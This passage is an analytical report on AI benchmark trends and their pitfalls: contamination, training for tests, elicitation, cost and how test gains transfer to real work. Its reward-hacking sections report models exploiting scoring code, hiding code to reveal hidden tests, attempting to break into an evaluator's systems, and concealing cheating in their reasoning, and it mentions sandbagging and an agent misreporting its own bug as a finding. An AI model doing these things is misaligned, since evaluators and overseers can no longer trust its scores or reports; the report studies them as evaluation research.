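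The measured rate also depends on the choice of last model. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic's public models gained about 13 points a year. The next table compares that rate with the rate after Sonnet 4.5. The unreleased model in the last row is invented.

| Last model after Sonnet 4.5 | Score | Rise since Sonnet 4.5 | Compared with the earlier rate |
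|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.5 | 22 points a year | 1.7 times |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 161.6 | 18 points a year | 1.4 times |
| Unreleased model, October 2026 | 170 | 23 points a year | 1.8 times |

With public models only, the estimate falls from 1.7 to 1.4 in six weeks because Anthropic released a slightly weaker model. Including one strong unreleased model raises it to 1.8. METR's own estimate is more robust because it uses a trend through many models, including three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out, and nearly every version gave a speed-up of about two.

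Including unreleased models is reasonable if the aim is to measure how fast a company's technology is improving. But it can bias the result if the analysis dates older models by their release and the newest ones by the end of their training. The newest models would then appear too early relative to the older ones, which would make the end of the trend line too steep.

### Other explanations for the second acceleration

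Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord reads Anthropic's scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Once Ord allows for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Epoch's two analyses also differ on whether to count a jump as part of the slope. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted.

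If the Mythos models had brought only a one-time jump, later models should have gone back to improving at the old rate. thezvi accepts that the public models alone could support this explanation, but argues that the internal models released since then rule it out. This seems to be the best public evidence against a one-time jump, though it depends on a few recent scores.

METR also considered whether Anthropic was just catching up with its competitors, because Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models. Epoch's data partly support that explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 3 points behind GPT-5 when it came out, whereas Claude Fable 5 took first place. The best score from any developer rose by 15 points a year between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet 4.5, and by 18 points a year from then until the release of Fable 5. The pace therefore increased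 by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.7 for Anthropic's public models over the same dates.

Extending the later period to GPT-6.2 Astra raises the rate for all developers to about 21 points a year, 1.4 times the rate in the earlier period. The estimate is rough because it depends on a single model, whose score comes from a later fit. Still, it suggests that catching up explains part of Anthropic's acceleration, but perhaps not all. The economist Karthik Tadepalli also tested the catch-up explanation on public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but found the result convincing.

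More spending is another possible cause. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. That computing power was still growing, but it had also been growing before October 2025, so it cannot easily explain a change of pace. METR's finding doesn't cover other spending, such as the computing power Anthropic needs to run the AI systems that help its researchers. "More spending" and "AI helping to build AI" are therefore partly the same explanation.

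AI companies have more money to spend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from adding together OpenAI's revenue, which had been growing about three- to fourfold a year, and Anthropic's, which had been growing about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, total growth would have sped up even if neither company was growing faster than before. Similarly, a record score could start rising faster when the lead passes from a slowly improving developer to a quickly improving one.

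More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Suppose a developer's technology improves by a steady 12 points a year. If the developer releases a model every 12 months, its newest public model is six months old on average. If it switches to a release every two months, the average age falls to one month. This five-month gain happens only once, so public scores rise by about 17 points in the year of the switch and by 12 points a year after that.

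This explanation is weak for the 2024 change, because Epoch found the same result when it filled in the scores between releases. It also fits poorly with METR's figure, which rose when METR added models that Anthropic had not released. METR itself raises a more serious doubt, which is that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In that case, some of the later acceleration would be a return to a normal pace.

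### Faster on tasks that are easy to check

Both accelerations appear mainly in mathematics, programming and other work with clear right answers. Epoch warns that its result may not hold elsewhere. Infobae reports that METR has similarly warned that its estimate could exaggerate the real improvement, because the index measures tasks that are easy to verify.

Reinforcement learning is a reason to expect models to improve faster at coding than at tasks such as giving business advice. To train a model to write code, a developer can let it attempt the same problem thousands of times and test each attempt automatically, which gives reliable feedback within seconds or minutes. Training a model this way to advise on how to run a company is much harder. The results may take years to appear and depend on many other things, and experts may disagree about whether the advice was good. Developers can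 ask people or other AI models to grade the advice, but this costs more than automatic tests or is more likely to reward answers that only sound right.

AI research includes both kinds of work. A program can check whether new training code runs faster, but it cannot as easily check whether a research question is worth a month of experiments. If AI speeds up only the first kind, the second will take up a growing share of researchers' time and limit the overall gain. For example, if coding takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project still takes 55% of its original time, which makes it only about 1.8 times as fast.

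Tests with clear answers can also fail to show an acceleration. Rodriguez reports that METR observed little acceleration in mathematics test scores, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A likely reason is that those tests are saturated.

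## How much of a higher score reflects greater capability?

A saturated test can hide progress, but other faults can raise a score without any gain in ability. A model may have seen the answers during training, or found a way to pass without doing the task. A newer model may also have been given better tools and a larger budget than its predecessor. These effects probably can't explain rises as large as the one from 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but they can easily reverse a close ranking. In one METR test, a model's time horizon was either 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how cheating was treated.

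### Contamination

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems described earlier, is especially open to contamination. Its problems are real bugs from 12 public Python projects, and many developers train their models on public code. A model trained on the original fix may be able to reproduce it without working out what was wrong.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives evidence that this happens. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting.

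OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's ID to give the fix with its line numbers. These results show that contamination is common among developers. OpenAI also found signs that models do better on problems they have seen, but it did not estimate how many points this adds to a score.

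Faulty tests make the problem worse. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. One task's tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. If none of those 82 tasks could be solved from the description alone, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%. A model that scored 90% would probably be remembering fixes or guessing hidden requirements.

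Evaluators can measure contamination more directly by keeping some items private and comparing scores on public and private items. The private items may be harder, so evaluators need to compare the size of the gap across models. Suppose one model scores 70% on public items and 60% on private ones, while another scores 80% and 60%. The private items seem to be about 10 points harder, and the other 10 points of the second model's gap may come from contamination.

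Tests of whether models do worse on private problems have had mixed results. Claude Opus 4.6 had a shorter time horizon on METR's private tasks, but GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI. All of SWE-bench Verified is public, so OpenAI instead had to test whether models had memorized the problems.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which draws on public and private code. The same memory test showed less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a later audit judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks to be broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

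The best score on those 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

OpenAI now favours tests that experts write in private and trained reviewers grade. These cost much more to make than tests built automatically from public code.

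### Training for the test

A developer can also raise a score without showing a model the test questions. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR's original suite had few tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the best models of 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, and the post notes that many of the tasks are cybersecurity contests. A developer that trained a model on such contests would lengthen the model's time horizon, perhaps without meaning to.

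The model really would be better at cybersecurity contests, but it would be a mistake to read its longer horizon as a gain in software work generally. Keeping the questions private doesn't prevent this. It helps more to use many different tests, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, and to add ones that developers have not had time to prepare for. The post shows that training could distort METR's results, but gives no evidence that a developer set out to distort them.

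### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described early cases of models exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code. When METR asked, the models could explain that users would not want this, so misunderstanding the task was not the cause.

On tasks that take people more than eight hours, agents hacked the test or cheated in some other way in at least 16% of apparently successful runs, according to METR's first Frontier Risk Report (May 2026), as summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). If an agent seemed to pass 60% of such tasks and 16% of its passes were illegitimate, its real success rate would be about 50%. The true share of illegitimate passes could be higher than 16%, since reviewers can count only the cheating they catch.

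METR normally counts detected cheating as failure, so its published horizons already account for much of it. But when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same basic scaffold (METR, 2026). In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would face. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs with detected cheating.

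| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave those runs out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count it as success | over 270 h | – |

None of the three figures is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Leaving the runs out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It relied instead on OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

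The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, that every model it checked in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. In one task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's own systems.

When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore uses another AI model to flag suspicious runs and has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar tool and has found past cases of leaked solutions and of models gaming the scoring program in its own agent tests. This review is slow, and it will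 miss more cheating if models get better at hiding it.

Some newer models seem to cheat less. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates across 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Cheating rate |
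|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates cannot simply be subtracted from benchmark scores, because they show how often a model cheats in Gray Swan's scenarios, and an ordinary benchmark may offer fewer chances to cheat or have better defences. The rates also depend on the scenarios. In October, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a similar test called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 11% on CheatBench, the lowest of any model, and that the next lowest was 39%. GPT-6.2 Astra had not yet come out.

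Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes be enough to stop it from cheating. METR likewise thinks that the wording of its prompts affects how often models cheat. If so, two evaluators could get different scores from the same model partly because one stated the rules more clearly.

### Elicitation

Cheating mostly makes a model look more capable than it is, while weak elicitation makes it look less capable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified nearly doubled when testers put more effort into elicitation. Newer models can still gain a lot from a better scaffold.

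A post by thezvi gives the ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games. It scored 70.3% with the standard setup, at a total cost of $24,200, and 100% with OpenAI's custom setup, for $4,100. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the two setups. Changing the setup added about 30 points for the newer model, while changing the model added fewer than eight on either setup. Comparing the old model on the standard setup with the new one on the custom setup would show a 37-point gain, most of it from the software around the model.

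The number of attempts allowed also affects a score, by an amount that depends on how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose a model passes half of a set of tasks on its first attempt, and a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. If the model has a 50% chance of passing every task on each attempt, its score rises to 87.5%. But if the tasks split as they did for GPT-5 near its time horizon, the model always passes a third, always fails a third and has even odds on the rest. Three attempts then raise the score only to 62.5%, and further attempts cannot raise it above 67%.

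If one of a model's three answers is correct, a grader can find it with an answer key, but a user without a key may not be able to. Scores that give credit for any correct attempt are therefore good evidence of what a model can sometimes do, but they don't reliably indicate what a user will get.

A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write, and one that is too small can stop a run before the model has finished. METR checks for this after each evaluation. A small budget is likely to hurt newer models more. In METR's tests on a machine-learning problem, described below, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 stopped improving their results early, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were still improving theirs after spending thousands of dollars. A test with a small budget would have missed much of the difference between the generations.

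One remedy is to raise the budget until the success rate levels off. METR (2026) observes that this does not give a well-defined score if performance never levels off. In that case, reporting the score at several budgets is more informative.

Better tools and larger budgets cannot fix every underestimate of a model's capability, because a model might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. thezvi warns users of GPT-6.2 Astra about sandbagging but gives no measurement of how often it happens.

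### Comparing models at the same cost

If a new model costs ten times as much to run as the old one, a higher score may partly reflect the extra spending. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on more expensive models, so record scores are a misleading measure of how much capability a given amount of money buys. A fairer comparison would give both generations the same budget for each task.

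Evaluators can also fix the score and compare the cost of reaching it. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this cost falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, performance that costs $1 today would cost about 8 cents in a year. Gundlach and colleagues had found that the cost fell five- to tenfold a year for frontier models.

The rates behind these averages vary widely. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Zhu's estimates equal falls of only 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold a year. The estimates all show a fall, but its rate depends heavily on which models and scores an analysis compares.

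Comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score also requires that both models can reach it. No budget would have got GPT-4 to 90% on FrontierMath, so there is no earlier cost to compare with a newer model's. Falling costs and rising top scores are therefore separate kinds of progress.

Toby Ord argues that if the cost of running the best agents grows faster than their METR time horizons, part of the trend reflects heavier spending, and agents are becoming less competitive with people. In a reply to this kind of worry, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates that running a frontier model on a task at its 50% horizon costs roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and finds that this share has not risen.

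Both points can be correct. If an agent's cost stays at 3% of the human cost while the horizon grows from one hour to 12, the cost of a task at the horizon also grows 12-fold, from $3 to $36 for human work worth $100 an hour. The agent is still just as cheap relative to a human, but a test that stopped every model at $3 would probably show a smaller rise in the horizon. Redwood's figure suggests that companies can afford to use the agents, but it is weaker evidence of how fast ability is growing at a fixed budget.

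### The NanoGPT experiment

METR (2026) tries to compare agents and people directly by cost. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Progress has been fairly regular, so one can estimate what the next improvement should cost.

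To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. The six records had taken about 140 hours in total and cut training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record, then adjusted the model's estimates upwards to match the interviews. The result was about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. This figure is very uncertain. One contributor remembered spending 40 hours on a change that the AI model estimated at about seven hours.

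Six AI models then worked alone from record 78, set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of its experiments. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran each apparent improvement more than 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The table shows how the two best results change with the assumed price of human work.

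| Model | Confirmed gain | Horizon at $1,000 per 1% | At $2,500 | At $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

The horizon for Opus 4.8 varies more than a hundredfold, so the dollar figures are weak evidence on their own. The $14,400 figure is also more than any agent spent, and it assumes further spending would have gained nothing. The difference between generations is more convincing, since the two oldest models gained nothing however much they spent. Even so, $3,300 is only a little over 1% of METR's $250,000 estimate for the value of people's work on the contest.

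METR's method probably underrates the agents somewhat. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs in most runs, whereas the human price excludes computing. METR thinks a more efficient setup would not change the horizons much. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the experiment left out newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the figures are already out of date as a measure of the frontier.

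The other measurement problems also affected this test. Some agents tried shortcuts, such as stopping training at the first check that happened to reach the target, and the contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of the two best models' speedup. When METR started agents from a much older record, it found signs that they had seen later solutions in training. Starting from a recent record avoids this, but that code already includes improvements made by AI, which leaves fewer for a new agent to find. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trained models on the contest, so METR could not tell.

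### Which results get published

Developers choose which tests and which rivals to show in their launch announcements. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI led with charts of nine tests, one of which was its own internal test. thezvi notes that most of the charts plot score against cost and show Anthropic's best models reaching similar scores at much higher prices. The first chart includes Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, which is very expensive, and some charts show only OpenAI's models.

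Outside results partly support OpenAI's message. On Artificial Analysis's index, Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum setting but ties with Astra at a lower setting, and no model gets Astra's score for less money. The charts are therefore reasonable evidence that Astra is cheap for its ability, but weaker evidence about how the two models compare on work OpenAI left out.

Developers can make a model appear to lead by choosing which results to publish, even when every published score is accurate. Suppose two models are equally good, and chance shifts the difference between their scores by about three points on each of ten tests. If one developer publishes only the five results that most favor its model, that model will appear to lead by about two points on average.

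Developers can also select among versions of a model. According to Stanford HAI, Meta drew criticism in 2025 for using specialised variants of Llama 4 to improve its leaderboard ranking. Critics also said Meta might have trained the model on test data, and Meta disputed the claims. A developer that privately tries several variants on the voting site LMArena and publishes the best one benefits from luck as well as skill.

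Independent testing reduces this problem, but it also leaves gaps. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, and at one point listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those without a published horizon. Developers can also attach conditions to access. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

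## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

Even without cheating or selective reporting, a score only measures how a model does on test tasks, and most jobs involve other kinds of task. In 2026, OpenAI, Google and a few research groups published records of how models do on actual work. Models succeed at this work much less often than their test results suggest, but OpenAI's records show fast improvement.

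### What tests leave out

Lee observes that most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Test designers need to give dozens of models the same task under the same conditions, so the task can't depend on a colleague's answer or on a codebase that changes every day. They also need to mark thousands of attempts, so a program usually has to do the marking.

Real work often differs from benchmark tasks. As Lee points out, tasks connect to other tasks and to other people, the goal may be unclear or may change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. In a benchmark, a model might have to fix a fault in a copy of a program so that a set of tests passes. An engineer with the same fault may first have to find out whether customers rely on the faulty behaviour and who else is changing that code. If the fix causes trouble, it may be months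 before anyone notices.

METR's original paper on time horizons lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes in his critique. Four of them are that a program scores every task, no task involves working or competing with anyone else, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

Some newer tests are closer to office work. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in autumn 2025 with tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped write the tasks, and expert graders compared each model's output with a person's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching people. But each prompt already contained the brief, the data and the formatting rules. Models seemed to do worse in occupations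 where people build relationships over time or work out what a client really wants.

A model can score very differently on two tests of the same subject. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 solved 77% of the olympiad-style problems in OpenAI's FrontierScience benchmark but only 25% of its open-ended research tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*. The research tasks may also be harder, so we can't attribute the whole 52-point gap to their being open-ended.

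Newer models still seem to have this weakness. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one blogger's impression rather than a measurement, though mostly negative feedback from other users supports it.

### OpenAI's records of its own research

The most detailed figures on real work come from OpenAI, whose researchers now delegate many tasks to coding agents. *Research acceleration*, its November 2026 report, gives estimated success rates for tasks that agents attempted on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

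The rates vary widely by kind of work. The table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
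| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The lowest rate in the table is for a kind of programming, even though tests suggest that programming is one of models' strongest skills. This may be because the code has to fit into a large private system and run very efficiently, whereas a benchmark problem usually needs only a small patch to a public project.

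OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, explains how the company judged success. An AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It grouped tasks by the estimated time a human would need. OpenAI updated the method for the November report, so some details may have changed.

Both steps leave room for error. TechRadar reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, and an AI classifier might miss the same mistakes. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could matter even more. If 30 tasks in 100 were uncertain and agents succeeded at 46% of the other 70, the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. (The 30 is invented.)

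OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because that rate measures how often agents succeed alone. The September report found that over half of the successful tasks of that length had needed at least one human intervention.

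### Did the agents improve, or did the tasks change?

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. The effect could be large. In a hypothetical case, researchers delegate only monitoring and code for running finished models, and the success rates stay at 79% and 25%. If monitoring grows from a quarter of the tasks to three quarters, the overall rate rises from about 39% to about 66% without any improvement in the agents.

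The mix of work that agents do at OpenAI seems to have shifted partly toward tasks with higher success rates. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category of work had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, the two categories with the highest success rates. OpenAI measured the amount of text agents produced, so the number of tasks may have changed differently.

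But researchers also began to delegate higher-level work, which is probably harder than older tasks of the same length and would have lowered the success rate.

The changing mix probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the March rate of 23% is below every rate in the table. If agents had been as good at each kind of work in March as they were later, no mix of these kinds could have averaged that low. This check is rough, because the rates in the table may include tasks of other lengths and OpenAI's records may include other kinds of work.

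### How far behind the benchmarks is real work?

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that task lengths projected from benchmarks are 33 times too long for OpenAI's real work and 41 times too long for Google's. Naam starts with METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, which is about four hours. Naam then extends it to newer models with the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI. In OpenAI's reports on real work, agents reached 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment by Naam. In a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, they did so on tasks of about nine minutes.

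Multiplying back gives projected horizons of about 6.2 hours for Google and 8.8 hours for OpenAI. Epoch AI gives Gemini 4 Argon a score of 166, 3.5 points above Claude Fable 5. If Mythos would score about the same as Fable 5, the rule gives Argon a horizon of 6.5 hours, close to the 6.2 hours Naam must have used for Google.

Naam's argument hardly depends on the rule of thumb, which is unreliable over long stretches of the index. The four hours METR measured for Mythos is already 27 times Google's nine minutes and 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

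The choice of an 80% success rate matters much more. METR's formula can convert OpenAI's published success rates into rough time horizons at 50% and 80% success. The calculation below assumes that tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2-fold |
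| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7-fold |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold |

The October 80% horizon matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, because Naam's figure includes an upward adjustment and the October figure does not. The October figure is also extrapolated from tasks of two hours or more down to tasks of 15 minutes, so it could easily be wrong.

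The gap is smaller at 50% success. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models, which seems to be a 50% horizon, is 14 to 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, roughly as fast as METR's horizons have grown since 2023, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predict, and uses this to argue that the gap is widening. It is much less clear from these rough figures that the gap is widening at 50%.

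An 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible requests, and the agents' tools sometimes break. If one request in ten were impossible, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would appear to be about six minutes. If more than one in five were impossible, agents could not reach 80% success at any task length. METR's tasks have far fewer of these problems.

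Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for these failures and says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change the overall conclusions. How much to allow is debatable. A good human assistant asks what an ambiguous request means, so handling such requests is arguably part of the job.

Another objection is that the benchmark and the company records may measure human time differently. METR times newcomers to a project, who are slower than people who know it. Naam accepts that this difference might be as much as tenfold. The gaps are larger than that, as he replies, but a tenfold correction would shrink them from 33 and 41 times to about 3 and 4. Correcting for the 5- to 18-fold difference that METR found in its own small comparison would leave a gap of roughly 2 to 8 times. At 50% success, the same correction could remove the gap entirely.

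OpenAI's September report describes its estimates only as the time a human would take, so it is unclear how much of this correction applies. If the estimates are for an expert who knows OpenAI's systems, the difference in human times probably explains most of Naam's gap.

The tasks also differ. A METR task is a complete assignment that comes with everything needed to do it, whereas a task in OpenAI's records is whatever a researcher asked for, and may be one step in a larger project that the agent knows little about. Agents can manage much longer work when people write a full specification. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a March 2026 post by a METR employee, notes that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested.

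Naam's factor of 33 to 41 is therefore a poor estimate of how much benchmarks overstate what models can do. The figures of nine and 16 minutes are more useful to a manager who wants to know how long a task an agent can do today with an 80% success rate.

### Work judged by the people who need it

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders checked the results against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

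Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The requirements the models missed also tended to be the hard ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one.

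The average share of requirements a model meets can rise for a long time before anyone can use its work unchecked. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, about 1% of its attempts would meet all ten. At 82% per requirement, the share would be 14%, and at 95% it would be 60%. Real requirements are not independent, so the true shares are probably higher at the lower scores, but most of the practical gain would still come when the average is already high.

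Epoch published another round in November, in which none of the six models met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the ECI. If Epoch kept the same tasks and rubrics, the best average rose by 17 points in about a month.

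Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. This gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's success rates, which depend on an AI classifier's judgement.

Epoch is one small organisation, and its staff chose both the tasks and the standard for judging them, so the scores may not apply to other workplaces. Still, Epoch now partly automates one task, basic chart-making. It dropped that task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

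METR added tasks that call for judgement to its November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. One task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Another was to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people.

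The first result is striking but hard to interpret without knowing how many human designs the same staff would have rejected. The second depends on whose scores count as correct, which is less clear in philosophy than in programming. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work, but said a fuller understanding would take much more research.

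Software maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, also apply stricter standards than automatic tests do. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that pass SWE-bench. At that rate, a score of 80% would mean that maintainers accept solutions to about 40% of the problems. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) gives poor code quality and broken project conventions as the reasons for rejection. A rejection at the first attempt doesn't make the work worthless, since a human contributor can usually revise a change after hearing the maintainer's objections.

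If maintainers always rejected half of the solutions that passed the tests, a rise in the test score from 40% to 80% would mean the share of acceptable solutions rose from 20% to 40%. That share would be half the test score, but it would still have doubled.

### Does AI save people time?

Agents that often fail can still be useful if people can check and correct their work quickly. In 2025, METR tested whether AI saves experienced software developers time overall. Using models from early that year made their work take 19% longer, according to ccm-design-engineer's *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*.

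That result is now dated, because the best models then had time horizons of about an hour. METR published an update on developer productivity on 24 February 2026. A week earlier, it had released an exploratory analysis that uses transcripts of coding agents' work to estimate how much time they save.

A simple formula shows how AI can cost people time at one point and save it later. Suppose that a task takes a person T minutes, that an agent succeeds with probability p, and that writing the request and checking the result take the person c minutes. If the person redoes the task by hand after a failure, the expected time is:

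c + (1 − p)T

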